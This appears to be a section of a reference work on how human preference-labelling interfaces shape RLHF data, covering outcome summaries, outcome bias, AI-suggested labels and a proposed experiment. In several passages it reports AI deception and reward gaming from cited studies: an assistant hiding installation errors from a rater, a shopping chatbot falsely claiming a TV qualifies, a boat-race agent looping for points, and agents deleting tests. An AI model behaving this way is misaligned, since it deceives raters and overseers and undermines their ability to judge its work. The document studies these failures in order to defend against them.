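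## Can a summary of the outcome stand in for the hidden reward?

Some of the information *FARPLS* added to the labelling screen was factual. The software measured features of each robot movement, highlighted those furthest from the average and linked them to frames of the video. An outcome summary goes further and lists what happened in the whole segment. Beside segment B of the van example, the rater would read "ended 2 moves from the goal, no coins" instead of "−3".

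### Facts without weights

When the hidden reward is a weighted sum of events, a displayed return combines how often each event happened with how much it is worth. A summary gives the rater only the counts. The rater has to supply the weights, written here as $v_i$, and the logistic rule becomes

$$P(A)=\mathrm{logistic}\Big(\sum_i v_i\,\big(n_i(A)-n_i(B)\big)\Big)$$

where $n_i(A)$ is the entry in field $i$ of segment A's summary. Two displayed totals were enough to give away two of the van's scoring rules, because each total was an equation in the weights. A list of counts has no total, so there is no equation to solve.

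| Summary field | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Moves made | 3 | 3 |
| Coins collected | 1 | 0 |
| Moves from the goal at the start | 5 | 5 |
| Moves from the goal at the end | 6 | 2 |

Segment A has one more coin than segment B, but B ends 4 moves closer to the goal. A rater who values a coin at one move scores A 3 points below B and chooses A 5% of the time. A rater who values a coin at six moves scores A 2 points above B and chooses A 88% of the time. Both raters read the same facts, and neither made a mistake. Showing them the partial return would have pushed both towards A, and showing them the regret would have pushed both towards B.

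Without the last row of the table, the segments would differ only in the coin, and both raters would choose A if they went by the summary alone. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people's labels towards partial return, and a summary that leaves out the van's final position could do the same.

### Writing the summary

The fields should come from a log of events, and someone should choose them without looking at the reward function. Asking people what they look for is a good way to start. Before building their system, the *FARPLS* researchers had 12 people compare 36 pairs of videos in which a robot arm moved cans into bins, and then interviewed them about their choices. Everyone put either safety or efficiency first. For safety they looked at collisions, distances and contact force, and for efficiency they looked at speed, path length, time and power use. Some said they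 would ignore certain specialised measures from the robotics literature, so an engineer writing the list alone might have included rows they couldn't use.

Another way to choose the fields for a summary is to collect reasons along with the labels. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of routes through an obstacle course, with tags such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path" to explain each choice. Their software logged features that matched the tags, including the distance to the goal and the smallest distance to an obstacle. The reward model received these features and the raters' screens did not show them, but the tags could still show which fields a summary needs.

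The outcome summaries for both segments need the same fields in the same order, including fields whose value is zero. If A's summary mentions a coin and B's doesn't mention coins, the rater can't tell whether B collected none or nobody counted. Highlighting an unusual feature helps raters notice it, but may also suggest that it is important.

The summary must leave out totals and any wording that praises or blames. "Wandered away from the goal" and "ended 6 moves from the goal" can describe the same three moves, but the first implies that they were bad. Green ticks, percentages of a maximum and prices in dollars can also leak the hidden reward's weights.

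The summary should also include drawbacks that the clip doesn't show. People interviewed for *FARPLS* couldn't see contact force or power use in the videos, but said they would consider both if they had the information. Reporting a hidden drawback does give raters a hint that it matters, as a torque reading would. Experimenters can weaken the hint by including everything that people asked for, whether or not the hidden reward depends on it.

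Even with a complete list of features, raters still have to work out what they want. One interviewee first thought it essential that the robot not knock a can over, but changed his priorities after seeing it knock one down and still pick it up. In the later experiment, 42 people labelled 105 pairs each. Those who used *FARPLS* found it easier to settle on criteria and noticed more details than those with an ordinary interface, but they took longer over each label. The system also chose the order of the pairs and monitored people's attention, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the features.

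### Events that the clip hides

The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object is the simplest case for showing raters more information. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 surprising results from AI research, that raters saw the hand from a single camera. Adding lines to show depth solved the problem, and a field reading "height of the object above the table: 0 cm" would also have exposed the trick.

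*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In its main example, an AI assistant installs two pieces of software and the rater sees only a log. The second installation may fail, and the assistant can add a command that suppresses the error message. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

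Suppose the rater gives 0 to skipping the program, −4 to a failure with a visible error and −6 to a failure with a hidden one. A rater who thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log hides an error values that log at $0.9\times0+0.1\times(-6)=-0.6$. This is better than −4, so the votes favour hiding errors unless the rater puts the chance at two thirds or higher. With the line "error messages suppressed: 1" in the summary, the rater would not have to guess.

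Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases in which the same events always look the same to the rater. If the agent that looks best to the rater isn't truly the best, it has at least one of two faults. The first is deceptive inflation, in which the agent leads the rater to overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best agent. The second is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real reward so that the rater underestimates it less. For example, an assistant overjustifies when it prints a long log that the user would rather not read, just to prove that an installation worked.

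Collecting more votes doesn't solve the problem, because two reward functions that differ only in how they value outcomes the rater can't tell apart will produce the same votes. Lang and colleagues gave a learning program information about what its simulated rater could see and believe. The program found the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary preference learning failed. In the fourth, the votes didn't contain enough information to identify the right behaviour.

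Lang and colleagues also point out that people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex situation, and suggest modelling what people expect about the "reward-relevant features" instead. A summary states such features directly. But overjustification can then return, because an agent trained on these labels may spend effort on improving a line in the summary. The agent could do more damage if it wrote the summary itself. Lang and colleagues leave that case out of their mathematics, but give the example of an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely reports that the savings are growing. The summary's fields should therefore come from the environment's log or from sensors, not from the agent's own account.

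### Judging after the consequences

Sometimes the important events happen after the clip ends. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS*, using chatbots that advise shoppers. Each shopper bought one of three products or nothing. Only the chatbot could see the full list of features. Utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the shopper's requirement. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

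Training on ratings given right after the conversation raised satisfaction, but utility fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way told a shopper who wanted an 8K television that two models had that resolution, although none did. When the ratings came after a simulation of the purchase and its result, satisfaction and utility rose together, and the chatbot said that no model qualified.

Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the chatbot can influence. A rater who has to predict the result relies on beliefs the chatbot has just shaped, so the chatbot can raise its rating by exaggerating. The simulated result doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product, which removes that advantage. They argue that this holds even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, because the chatbot can't control the simulation's errors.

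A language model played the shopper and gave all the training labels. The method also improved both utility and satisfaction in an online study with people, but that study tested the trained chatbots, not how human raters change their labels once they see a result. The simulated judges also learned whether the product met the requirement, which is the main part of the utility score, so some of the gain is what one would expect from showing raters most of the hidden reward.

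The chatbot knew whether the television had 8K resolution. The outcome revealed a fact that already made the advice bad when the chatbot gave it. In other tasks, the outcome may reveal only good or bad luck.

### When a good outcome follows a bad decision

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions. In one, a physician decided to operate on a man with heart pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Each student saw the case once with a successful operation and once with a fatal one, with other cases in between.

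Across seven such pairs, success raised the average rating by 0.70. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons and the failed version higher in 9%. Many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller.

Medical cases leave room for doubt about what the physician knew, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles. They told 40 students that a fair roulette wheel decided the results and that the person choosing had no extra information. In one case, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300.

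| Decision | Scale | Average rating after a good outcome | Average rating after a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses heart surgery | −3 to 3 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Man gambles on the $300 | −30 to 30 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| Man takes the $200 and learns how the gamble would have ended | −30 to 30 | 15.1 (it would have lost) | 9.3 (it would have won) |

In the last row, even the result of a gamble that the man didn't take changed the rating of his choice.

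The effect is reliable. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. The decision's average rating was 1.78 when the surgery succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. No group rated the decision without being told an outcome, so we can't tell whether success raised ratings or failure lowered them.

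Reminding raters to ignore luck may not help much. When Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes should count, seven said no but showed the bias anyway. Most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants thought outcomes should count, and the 44 who disagreed also gave higher ratings after success (1.71 against 0.96).

Baron and Hershey consider some uses of an outcome reasonable. An outcome is useful evidence when the rater doesn't know the odds. Suppose a tunnel in the van's world works either 80% or 20% of the time, and the rater considers both equally likely. After one success, the rater should expect the tunnel to work 68% of the time, up from 50%. If the screen shows that the tunnel works half the time, the same success shouldn't change that estimate. A summary of a chance event should therefore give the result and, if known, the odds.

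The damage to the learned reward depends on the preference model. An algorithm that assumes regret will treat a vote for a lucky gamble as evidence that gambling was the right decision. One that assumes partial return will learn to value the winning result, and the agent can learn the odds during training. But the votes may not show how bad losing is. A rater who always prefers a win to a safe route, and a safe route to a crash, gives the same votes whether the crash dents a bumper or destroys the van.

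### A risky path that worked

A driving agent can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer one inland. In a clip of the cliff road, the car arrives early and undamaged, so a summary of time and damage would make that road look better. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) use this case in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* to argue that the best label depends on what the agent will be able to do after training. If the agent can't copy the clip exactly, a preference for the cliff road may teach it to take that road and drive off the edge.

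In a small example, a safe action gives 0, and a risky one leads to a second choice, where the agent either wins 10 or loses 10. If the trained agent will choose wrongly more than half the time, the rater should prefer the safe action, even though a perfect agent would always take the risk and win.

Dandekar and colleagues then simulated labellers who judged routes across a grid with two cliffs. The trained agents sometimes moved at random, and the labellers assumed either the true rate of random moves or a different one. The table gives the agents' average returns.

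| Share of random moves | Labeller assumes none | Labeller assumes the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

At 50%, labellers who assumed the agent was flawless taught it to walk beside the cliffs, and it often fell. At 30%, the difference was small, and the 95% confidence intervals just overlapped. At 10%, the wrong assumption gave the better result, so accurate beliefs about the agent don't always produce the best labels.

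An earlier episode can change how people label later ones by changing what they expect the agent to do next. In the same study, three groups of 46 people compared 15 pairs of driving videos, each with a faster and a more cautious drive. Beforehand, one group watched the car overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched no video. The group that saw the crash leaned more towards the cautious drives than the group that saw the safe overtaking (p = 0.015), though neither differed reliably from the third group.

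The raters were thinking about future drives, not about how a past gamble turned out, so this isn't outcome bias. An outcome summary can still mislead both kinds of rater in the same way, by leaving out what nearly happened. A field such as "moves made beside the cliff: 4" would help. If the task runs in a simulator, the experimenters could also restart the current agent from the same point 20 times and report how often it fell. Neither field needs a reward function, and the second would give the rater much more information than one lucky run.

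### When the summary is the reward

In some tasks, a summary of the outcome reveals the hidden reward because the rater doesn't have to judge how much each fact matters. If the reward is 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 otherwise, "parcel delivered: yes" means the reward is 1. Pong has two kinds of event, points won and points lost, but anyone can guess that they count equally and work out the return from "won 3, lost 5".

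In the robot hand task, the object's height is the most useful thing to show the rater, but it nearly reveals the hidden reward if that reward is simply a successful lift. A laboratory could measure the height without a written reward, so it passes the test for leakage. However, a team that can log a successful lift could also train the agent on it directly, so an experiment with this summary would show very little about what human judgement adds.

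A summary can also fail by leaving out something the rater cares about. In the earlier example, the rater wanted the van to take the road even though crossing a lawn was shorter. If the experimenters base the summary's fields on the hidden reward, it will list the moves and the arrival but not the lawn. It will then make the shorter route look better, just as a displayed return would.

A summary of the outcome can also protect against a bad reward if its fields are well chosen. Dharna and colleagues retell the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent trained on the score circled a lagoon and kept knocking over the same three targets. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but it scored 20% more on average than human players. The score gives a rater a reason to prefer this agent, but a field showing that the boat didn't finish gives the rater a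 reason not to.

Experimenters can check in advance how close a summary comes to the reward. They would take pairs of segments with known hidden returns, show people the summaries without the clips or the scoring rules, and count how often they pick the segment with the higher return. Guessing gives 50%, and a figure near 100% means the summary can replace the reward. A second group should judge the same pairs from the clips alone. A score of 90% from the summaries is a concern if the clips give only 65%, but not if the clips also give 90%.

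A computer could run a version of this check by fitting weights to the summary fields, but its score would be an upper limit on what the summary reveals. If the summary lists every event that the hidden reward counts, the fitted weights will order every pair correctly, even when no rater could have guessed those weights. The score from people is therefore closer to the actual leak.

### Clips with similar returns

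The check measures agreement with the hidden reward, which isn't the same as being right. In a study by Kharyal and colleagues, eight raters often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. The clips showed Hopper, a jumping robot, and Reacher, an arm that should move its tip to a target and keep it there. Each rater chose how many grades to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12.

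These raters also had instructions on what to value. For Hopper, the instructions ranked behaviors from worst to best as an immediate fall, a brief attempt to stand, a single hop, and several hops in a row. For Reacher, they ranked staying near the target above reaching it several times, and slow, controlled movement above fast, unstable movement. Because the return combines such qualities into one number, an arm that touches the target and swings away could earn about the same return as one that hovers nearby throughout, but a rater following the instructions would be right to grade them differently.

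Some of the differences between the human ratings and the hidden reward may have been mistakes. Agents trained on the human ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings that followed the hidden reward exactly. That would happen if the raters made random mistakes that averaged out, or if they had their own priorities that had little effect on the agents' final behaviour. Asking people to rate some clips twice would help tell these explanations apart, because only the random mistakes should change between viewings.

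Labels that agree less with the hidden return after raters see a summary aren't necessarily worse. To check, experimenters could ask each rater beforehand how many extra moves a coin is worth and compare the labels with that answer. A rater who answers six and then chooses segment A has given a correct label, even though the detour gives that segment a lower hidden return.

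## Do the same effects appear when people rate language models?

Someone who rates a chatbot usually compares two written answers to the same prompt. The screen can also show a reward model's score for each answer, another AI's suggested label or critique, the names of the models that wrote the answers, or a reference answer to compare them with. For most such prompts, it can't leak a reward function because nobody has written one.

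A reward model's score comes from earlier raters' labels, so it isn't a hidden reward. New labels that follow the score repeat those raters' mistakes as well as their good judgements. A reference answer is closer to a leak when the task has one right answer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that in mathematics, software can create preference labels by choosing a correct solution over an incorrect one. A rater who only checks whether an answer matches the reference does no more than that software.

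### What labelling screens show

Lambert describes several real interfaces. An early one from Anthropic showed a conversation and two possible replies, with room for notes and an overall rating. ChatGPT has asked ordinary users to choose between two replies, and the public comparison site Arena also lets users declare a tie. A demo from the Allen Institute for AI has thumbs up and down buttons for a single reply. Lambert mentions no scores, suggested labels or reference answers in these interfaces. But he notes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect them, so outsiders know little about what paid raters see.

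AI suggestions are better documented in text annotation, where people often review labels proposed by a language model. A well-known prompt for AI judges, reprinted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an earlier version of Lambert's book, includes an instruction not to favour certain assistants' names.

Lambert calls interface design "more of an art than a science", and *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes user research on feedback interfaces as scarce, so most of the evidence on displays comes from related tasks.

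### Labels suggested by an AI

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to tag quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. In each group, five people tagged each of the same 200 quotes. One group worked without help, while the others saw GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list, as a list labelled as coming from AI, or as tags already highlighted.

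People accepted so many suggestions that the distribution of tags changed significantly. They felt more confident but didn't work faster. People averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although those who saw suggestions also had to rate them. They failed comprehension checks no more often than people without help, so the suggestions apparently didn't stop them from reading the quotes.

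The themes are open to interpretation, so a changed tag isn't necessarily worse. Using the new tags to grade the language models is more clearly a problem. When Schroeder and colleagues did this, the models' measured performance rose significantly. The models' predictions had influenced those tags, which can inflate scores much as ordinary leakage does when information about the target reaches a model.

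### Verdicts and evidence

Fact-checking lets researchers count the rater's mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked people whether sentences written by the Gemini language model were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between valid runs as its confidence. They accepted its verdict when confidence was above 62% and gave the other 280 sentences to people.

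| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 | Accuracy on the 280 uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People only, majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without help | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people who saw evidence | 91.3% | About 85% |

The 85% is a calculation from the other figures, assuming that the AI still judged the same 1,638 sentences.

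In ten experiments with separate groups of raters, Jain and colleagues varied which parts of the AI fact-checker's output people saw. Seeing only search results and quotes helped people when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. Displays that included the AI's verdict and confidence led people to rely on it too much.

Whether a display helps overall depends on how often the AI is right. Let $a$ be that share, $g$ the accuracy that raters gain when the AI is right, and $l$ the accuracy they lose when it is wrong. Then

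$$\text{change in accuracy}=a\,g-(1-a)\,l$$

Across all the sentences, $a$ is 0.877, so a display helps unless the loss is more than about seven times the gain. On the 280 uncertain sentences, $a$ is 0.605, so a display stops helping once the loss is just over one and a half times the gain. Showing a verdict could therefore improve labels in a general test but worsen them on the sentences that most need human judgement. Jain and colleagues found that the display that helped most on the full set wasn't the one that helped most on the uncertain sentences.

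The evidence in this study resembles an outcome summary, and the verdict resembles a displayed return. But evidence can settle whether a sentence is accurate, while a rater comparing two chatbot answers may know all the facts and still have to weigh accuracy against tone or length. As raters improved with practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading displays made their ratings worse.

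Critiques have had mixed results. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work on CriticGPT, a model that points out flaws in an answer. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

Seeing an AI make mistakes doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked AI-generated labels for ten tables of emissions data. The AI's accuracy on the first three tables had no effect on how they treated the other seven. People with a more negative attitude to AI corrected it more often, including when it was right, but were more accurate overall.

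Suggestions can also help people notice what they would otherwise miss. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project in which annotators marked what a text revealed about its speaker, such as being vegetarian. The labels they applied were usually right, but for many labels they missed about half the cases, some of which a language model found. These figures come from texts on which people and the model had disagreed, so annotators probably missed a smaller share of cases in the full collection. To avoid anchoring, annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own first judgement.

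### Do raters recognise their own choices?

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters notice when a screen misreports their choice. Fifty crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. After 10 of the choices, each worker saw the answer they had supposedly selected and had to explain why it was better. In four of these 10 cases, the screen showed the answer they had rejected. Workers objected in 18 of the 200 such trials (9%).

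The swap came after the choice, so it changed none of the recorded votes. The experiment therefore can't show how far a display moves votes. An unnoticed swap also didn't always mean that the person had adopted the other answer:

| What the explanation described | Trials |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 |
| The answer the person had chosen | 69 |
| The rejected answer on the screen | 42 |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 |

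Language models did most of this sorting, with manual checks. The 42 explanations that matched the rejected answer show that some people will justify whatever choice the screen attributes to them. This is a risk for studies that collect reasons with votes to learn what raters value, as Nayak and colleagues did for routes through an obstacle course.

Wu also flipped votes in the training data at random. In a small reward model, flipping about 16% of them halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. In a larger one, halving the gap took about 33%. Accuracy on unaltered test votes barely changed at first, falling by 0.9 percentage points when Wu flipped 10% of the training votes for the small model.

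A smaller gap doesn't always mean a worse reward model. Suppose raters choose one answer 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2 under the Bradley-Terry rule. If 16% of the votes flip at random, that answer gets 77% of them, and a model that fits the new votes perfectly has a gap of 1.2. The gap has shrunk by almost half, but the order of the answers is the same.

Errors on close pairs did more damage. When Wu flipped the 30% of votes with the smallest gaps, the small model disagreed with the original one on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% after flipping the 30% with the largest gaps. A displayed score could also most easily decide a vote on close pairs, as in Cao and colleagues' robot experiment. But Wu flipped these votes by script, so the result doesn't show how often a display would reverse them.

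AI judges can be surprisingly easy to sway. Wu tested fifteen language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. When Wu calmly told them they had picked the answer they had actually rejected, nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time and the other six 4% to 33% of the time. When Wu instead identified their choice correctly but called the other answer much better and urged them to reconsider, the median judge gave in 91% of the time, across the thirteen models with clean data.

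### Unstable ratings

A display can influence raters more when they have no firm preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings of language models are made without one. They looked for people who had rated the same or similar content more than once in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms.

In PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical reply to an identical prompt differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as showing no real preference and 14 as showing a preference formed on the spot. These classifications are interpretations, since the raters didn't explain why their scores changed.

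PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The wording of the rated item changed here, whereas Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed the question in their delivery task.

Ghafouri and colleagues then found that the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that inconsistency skews ratings towards leniency rather than simply averaging out.

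The scale may explain part of the link. A person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has a high average and little room to be inconsistent. Removing people at random would also reverse some close majorities, so inconsistency can't explain the whole 18.6%. The new majorities aren't necessarily more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

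This analysis used existing ratings and did not experimentally vary what the screen showed. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) randomly assigned people to read or listen to AI answers. It reports that ratings depended on the order of the answers, their length and how far the rater had got through the session. The change over the session resembles the drift in ratings of agents, but fatigue could cause it as easily as contrast with earlier answers.

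### Knowing that a choice will train an AI

People who label data for a language model generally know that their choices will train it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) tested whether knowing this changes how people play the ultimatum game. In the game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so turning down an unfair offer costs money.

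WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes a study of five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people and payouts between $1 and $6. Some participants learned that their responses would train an AI to propose splits. They changed their choices to teach it to make fair offers, even when they wouldn't benefit from the training. Those who had trained an AI kept up the new behaviour in a later session, even though the researchers told them that their responses would no longer train one.

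In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), the same researchers had people train an AI that would respond to offers. Participants could have earned more, both immediately and in the follow-up session, by accepting unfair offers, but they tended to reject them. The researchers take this as a sign that participants relied more on intuition than on calculation.

This shift is an error if the label is supposed to record what the rater would choose privately, but it may be an improvement if the label is supposed to record how an AI should behave. Treiman and colleagues studied offers of money, so the size of the shift is weak evidence of how large it would be when people compare chatbot answers. But raters also see any sentence in the instructions about what the labels are for, and they may respond to it.

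### Preference collection as survey design

Survey researchers treat the wording of a question, the available answers and the instructions as parts of the measurement. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback is partly a survey, since it collects, filters and combines people's judgements. They examined OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards, focusing on how companies select and instruct raters. They conclude that current practice falls short of survey standards, for instance in defining whose opinions the raters represent and checking that a question measures what it is supposed to.

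The answer options people are given can affect their responses. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research in which adding "I don't know" as an option in a survey dramatically changed the distribution of answers. Lambert describes eight-point preference scales with no midpoint, so a rater with no preference has to pick a side.

D'Alonzo and colleagues also compare preference collection to content moderation, because it determines what a model may produce. On this view, a company may want its instructions to override raters' own opinions. If the instructions forbid medical advice, a rater who likes such advice should still vote against it. This reasoning doesn't justify letting a reward model's score override raters' opinions, because a score gives them no rule to apply. D'Alonzo and colleagues base their argument on a critical reading of documents, so it identifies weak points in the process but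 doesn't measure how much they change labels.

### The rater's condition

Stressful work could shift many raters' votes in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a way to look for this shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and without conditions.

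Suppose strain affects 20% of votes and raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer from 50% to 65%. The comforting answer then gets 53% of all votes, and collecting more of them doesn't remove the extra 3 points. A reward model that fits these votes puts the comforting answer 0.12 ahead. Training can enlarge the effect, multiplying the odds of that answer by

$$\exp(0.12/\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. With $\lambda=0.1$, the odds more than triple.

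All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from preference raters, and the reports of strain that they cite come mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Their five predictions and audit are proposals. Testing one prediction, that raters favour comforting answers more as they see more distressing content, would require records that only companies hold. The planned pilot would compare how three versions of Tulu 3, an open language model, answer 200 prompts, to test whether the proposed measures of comforting language work. The researchers acknowledge that it couldn't show whether raters' stress caused any difference.

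The same arithmetic applies to showing raters an AI's verdict. If the verdict appears beside every pair, it can affect 100% of the votes instead of 20%. Raters who follow the same verdict will also agree with each other more, so the bias could look like better work in a quality check based on agreement.

### Agents on long tasks

When a language model works as an agent, for example by repairing a large program, the rater may not be able to read everything it did. Test results and the final state of the files then serve as an outcome summary. The earlier reasoning about summaries applies here too, because it doesn't depend on whether the agent moves a robot or edits code. For example, a field that reads "tests deleted: 2" lets the rater see a shortcut they would miss if the summary said only "all tests pass".

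There is less support here for the claim that evidence helps raters more than verdicts do. Jain and colleagues used single sentences partly because good reference labels were easier to get for them. A few quotes may be enough to check a sentence, but a few excerpts from hours of work can omit the step that mattered. Raters might then trust misleading evidence as readily as a misleading verdict. But a rater who can run the finished program can check the work in a way the fact-checkers couldn't.

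Schroeder and colleagues' results on suggested labels also come from short texts. An AI reviewer that summarises an agent's work and recommends a rating could have a stronger influence, since disagreeing would take the rater much more work. The closest evidence on delayed outcomes is the shopping-chatbot study, in which a language model gave the training ratings. None of these experiments measured how people's ratings of a long agent run change when they see its test results.

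## How can an experiment separate anchoring from useful information?

Raters may follow a displayed return because it is useful evidence, or because of anchoring, a demand effect or a shortcut. An experiment can tell these apart only if it shows some raters numbers that carry no information about the clips. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't include such numbers.

Research on online recommendations offers a precedent. In the laboratory experiments of *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, people saw a system's predicted rating before giving their own. In two of the studies, they were rating a television programme they had just watched. When the researchers raised or lowered the prediction, people's ratings moved in proportion. But the shift depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so the number alone can't explain it.

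### A proposed design

The design below is this reference's own proposal. It uses the delivery task, but any task with a hidden reward would do.

Raters learn the goal and practise driving without a score on the screen, and nobody tells them the point values. Before labelling, they say how many extra moves a coin is worth to them. This records part of their standard before any number can affect it. Wu also suggests having raters state their criteria before choosing.

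The researchers divide the clips into blocks of 50 pairs and recruit one rater per display for each block, so that every pair gets a label under every display. They assign displays to raters at random. Each rater keeps the same display throughout, because someone who notices a false number may distrust true ones later.

| Display | What the rater sees beside each clip |
|---|---|
| Clips only | Nothing |
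| True return | The clip's partial return |
| Shuffled return | The partial return of some other clip |
| Irrelevant number | A number in the same range, which the instructions describe as a random file number |
| Outcome summary | Moves, coins, and distance from the goal at the start and end |

Shuffled returns look plausible because they are real scores from other clips. The software draws a new set for each rater. It should leave crashes out of the shuffle, because a rater who saw −50 beside an undamaged van would realize the score belonged to another clip.

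The researchers also vary the instructions to measure demand effects. Half of the people who see true or shuffled returns read that the software prints the numbers for everyone and that they can ignore them. The other half get no explanation. This makes seven groups.

| Comparison | What it measures | What it rules out as the cause of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| True return with clips only | The whole effect of the display | Nothing |
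| Shuffled return with clips only | The pull of a number that raters have reason to believe | Useful information, since the number has none |
| Irrelevant number with clips only | The pull of a number that raters know is meaningless | Useful information and mistaken trust in the number; demand is also unlikely |
| Shuffled return with and without the extra instruction | How much of the pull the instruction removes | Demand, if the pull stays the same |
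| Outcome summary with clips only | The effect of facts without a total | Anchoring on a total, and comparing totals as a shortcut |

A rater who trusts a shuffled return has been misled but isn't necessarily biased, because relying on the return would be reasonable if it were accurate. The effect of shuffled returns is therefore roughly an upper limit on anchoring. The effect of the file numbers is closer to a lower limit, since people may pay less attention to a number they know is meaningless.

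To check separately for shortcuts, experimenters could end each session with a pair in which one clip shows the van hitting a sheep but has a good score beside it. Anyone who chooses that clip either didn't watch it or deferred completely to the score.

Showing raters shuffled returns deceives them, so the researchers should explain afterwards which numbers were false and why, and let raters withdraw their labels. Before explaining, they should ask each rater what the study seemed to be about and whether the numbers affected their labels. The answers can reveal demand effects but can't rule out anchoring, because most participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiments denied an influence that was real. The researchers should permanently tag labels given beside false numbers to keep them out of the training data for any real system. They can still fit reward models to these labels for the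 comparison and delete the models afterwards.

### What to measure

The simplest measure of a change in labels is how often raters pick the clip with the higher displayed number. For shuffled returns and file numbers, this rate should be about 50% if the numbers have no influence. Counting how many labels differ from the clips-only labels is less informative because two people often disagree about a pair even when they see the same screen.

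Agreement with a target statistic, such as partial return or regret, gives a lead of 1 point the same weight as a lead of 50. Cross-entropy depends on the size of the lead. A vote against a lead of 3 adds 3.05 to the loss, while a vote against a lead of 1 adds 1.31. Cross-entropy also falls when raters simply become more consistent, so researchers should calculate it for both return and regret.

The weight on the displayed number comes from a version of the earlier logistic rule:

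$$P(i\text{ picks }A\text{ in pair }j)=\mathrm{logistic}\big(v_j+(L_g+b_i)\,d_{ij}\big)$$

Here $v_j$ is how strongly raters favour A in pair $j$ without a display, and $d_{ij}$ is the difference between the numbers that rater $i$ sees. $L_g$ is the average weight on that difference in group $g$, and $b_i$ is how far rater $i$ departs from the average. With shuffled returns, raters in the two instruction groups see different numbers beside the same pair, so the effect of the numbers can be separated from the pair's own merits. A true return is the same for everyone, so its weight can be estimated only by comparison with the clips-only group. If true and shuffled returns get the same weight, raters probably aren't checking the numbers against what they see.

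Response time helps identify shortcuts, since a rater who answers before the clips finish can't have watched them in full. It doesn't separate anchoring from demand, because both can affect a rater who watches every frame.

Finally, the researchers can train an agent on each group's labels and calculate its return under the hidden reward. Return can't be the only measure when raters saw that reward, because the van's shortcut across the lawn would count as an improvement.

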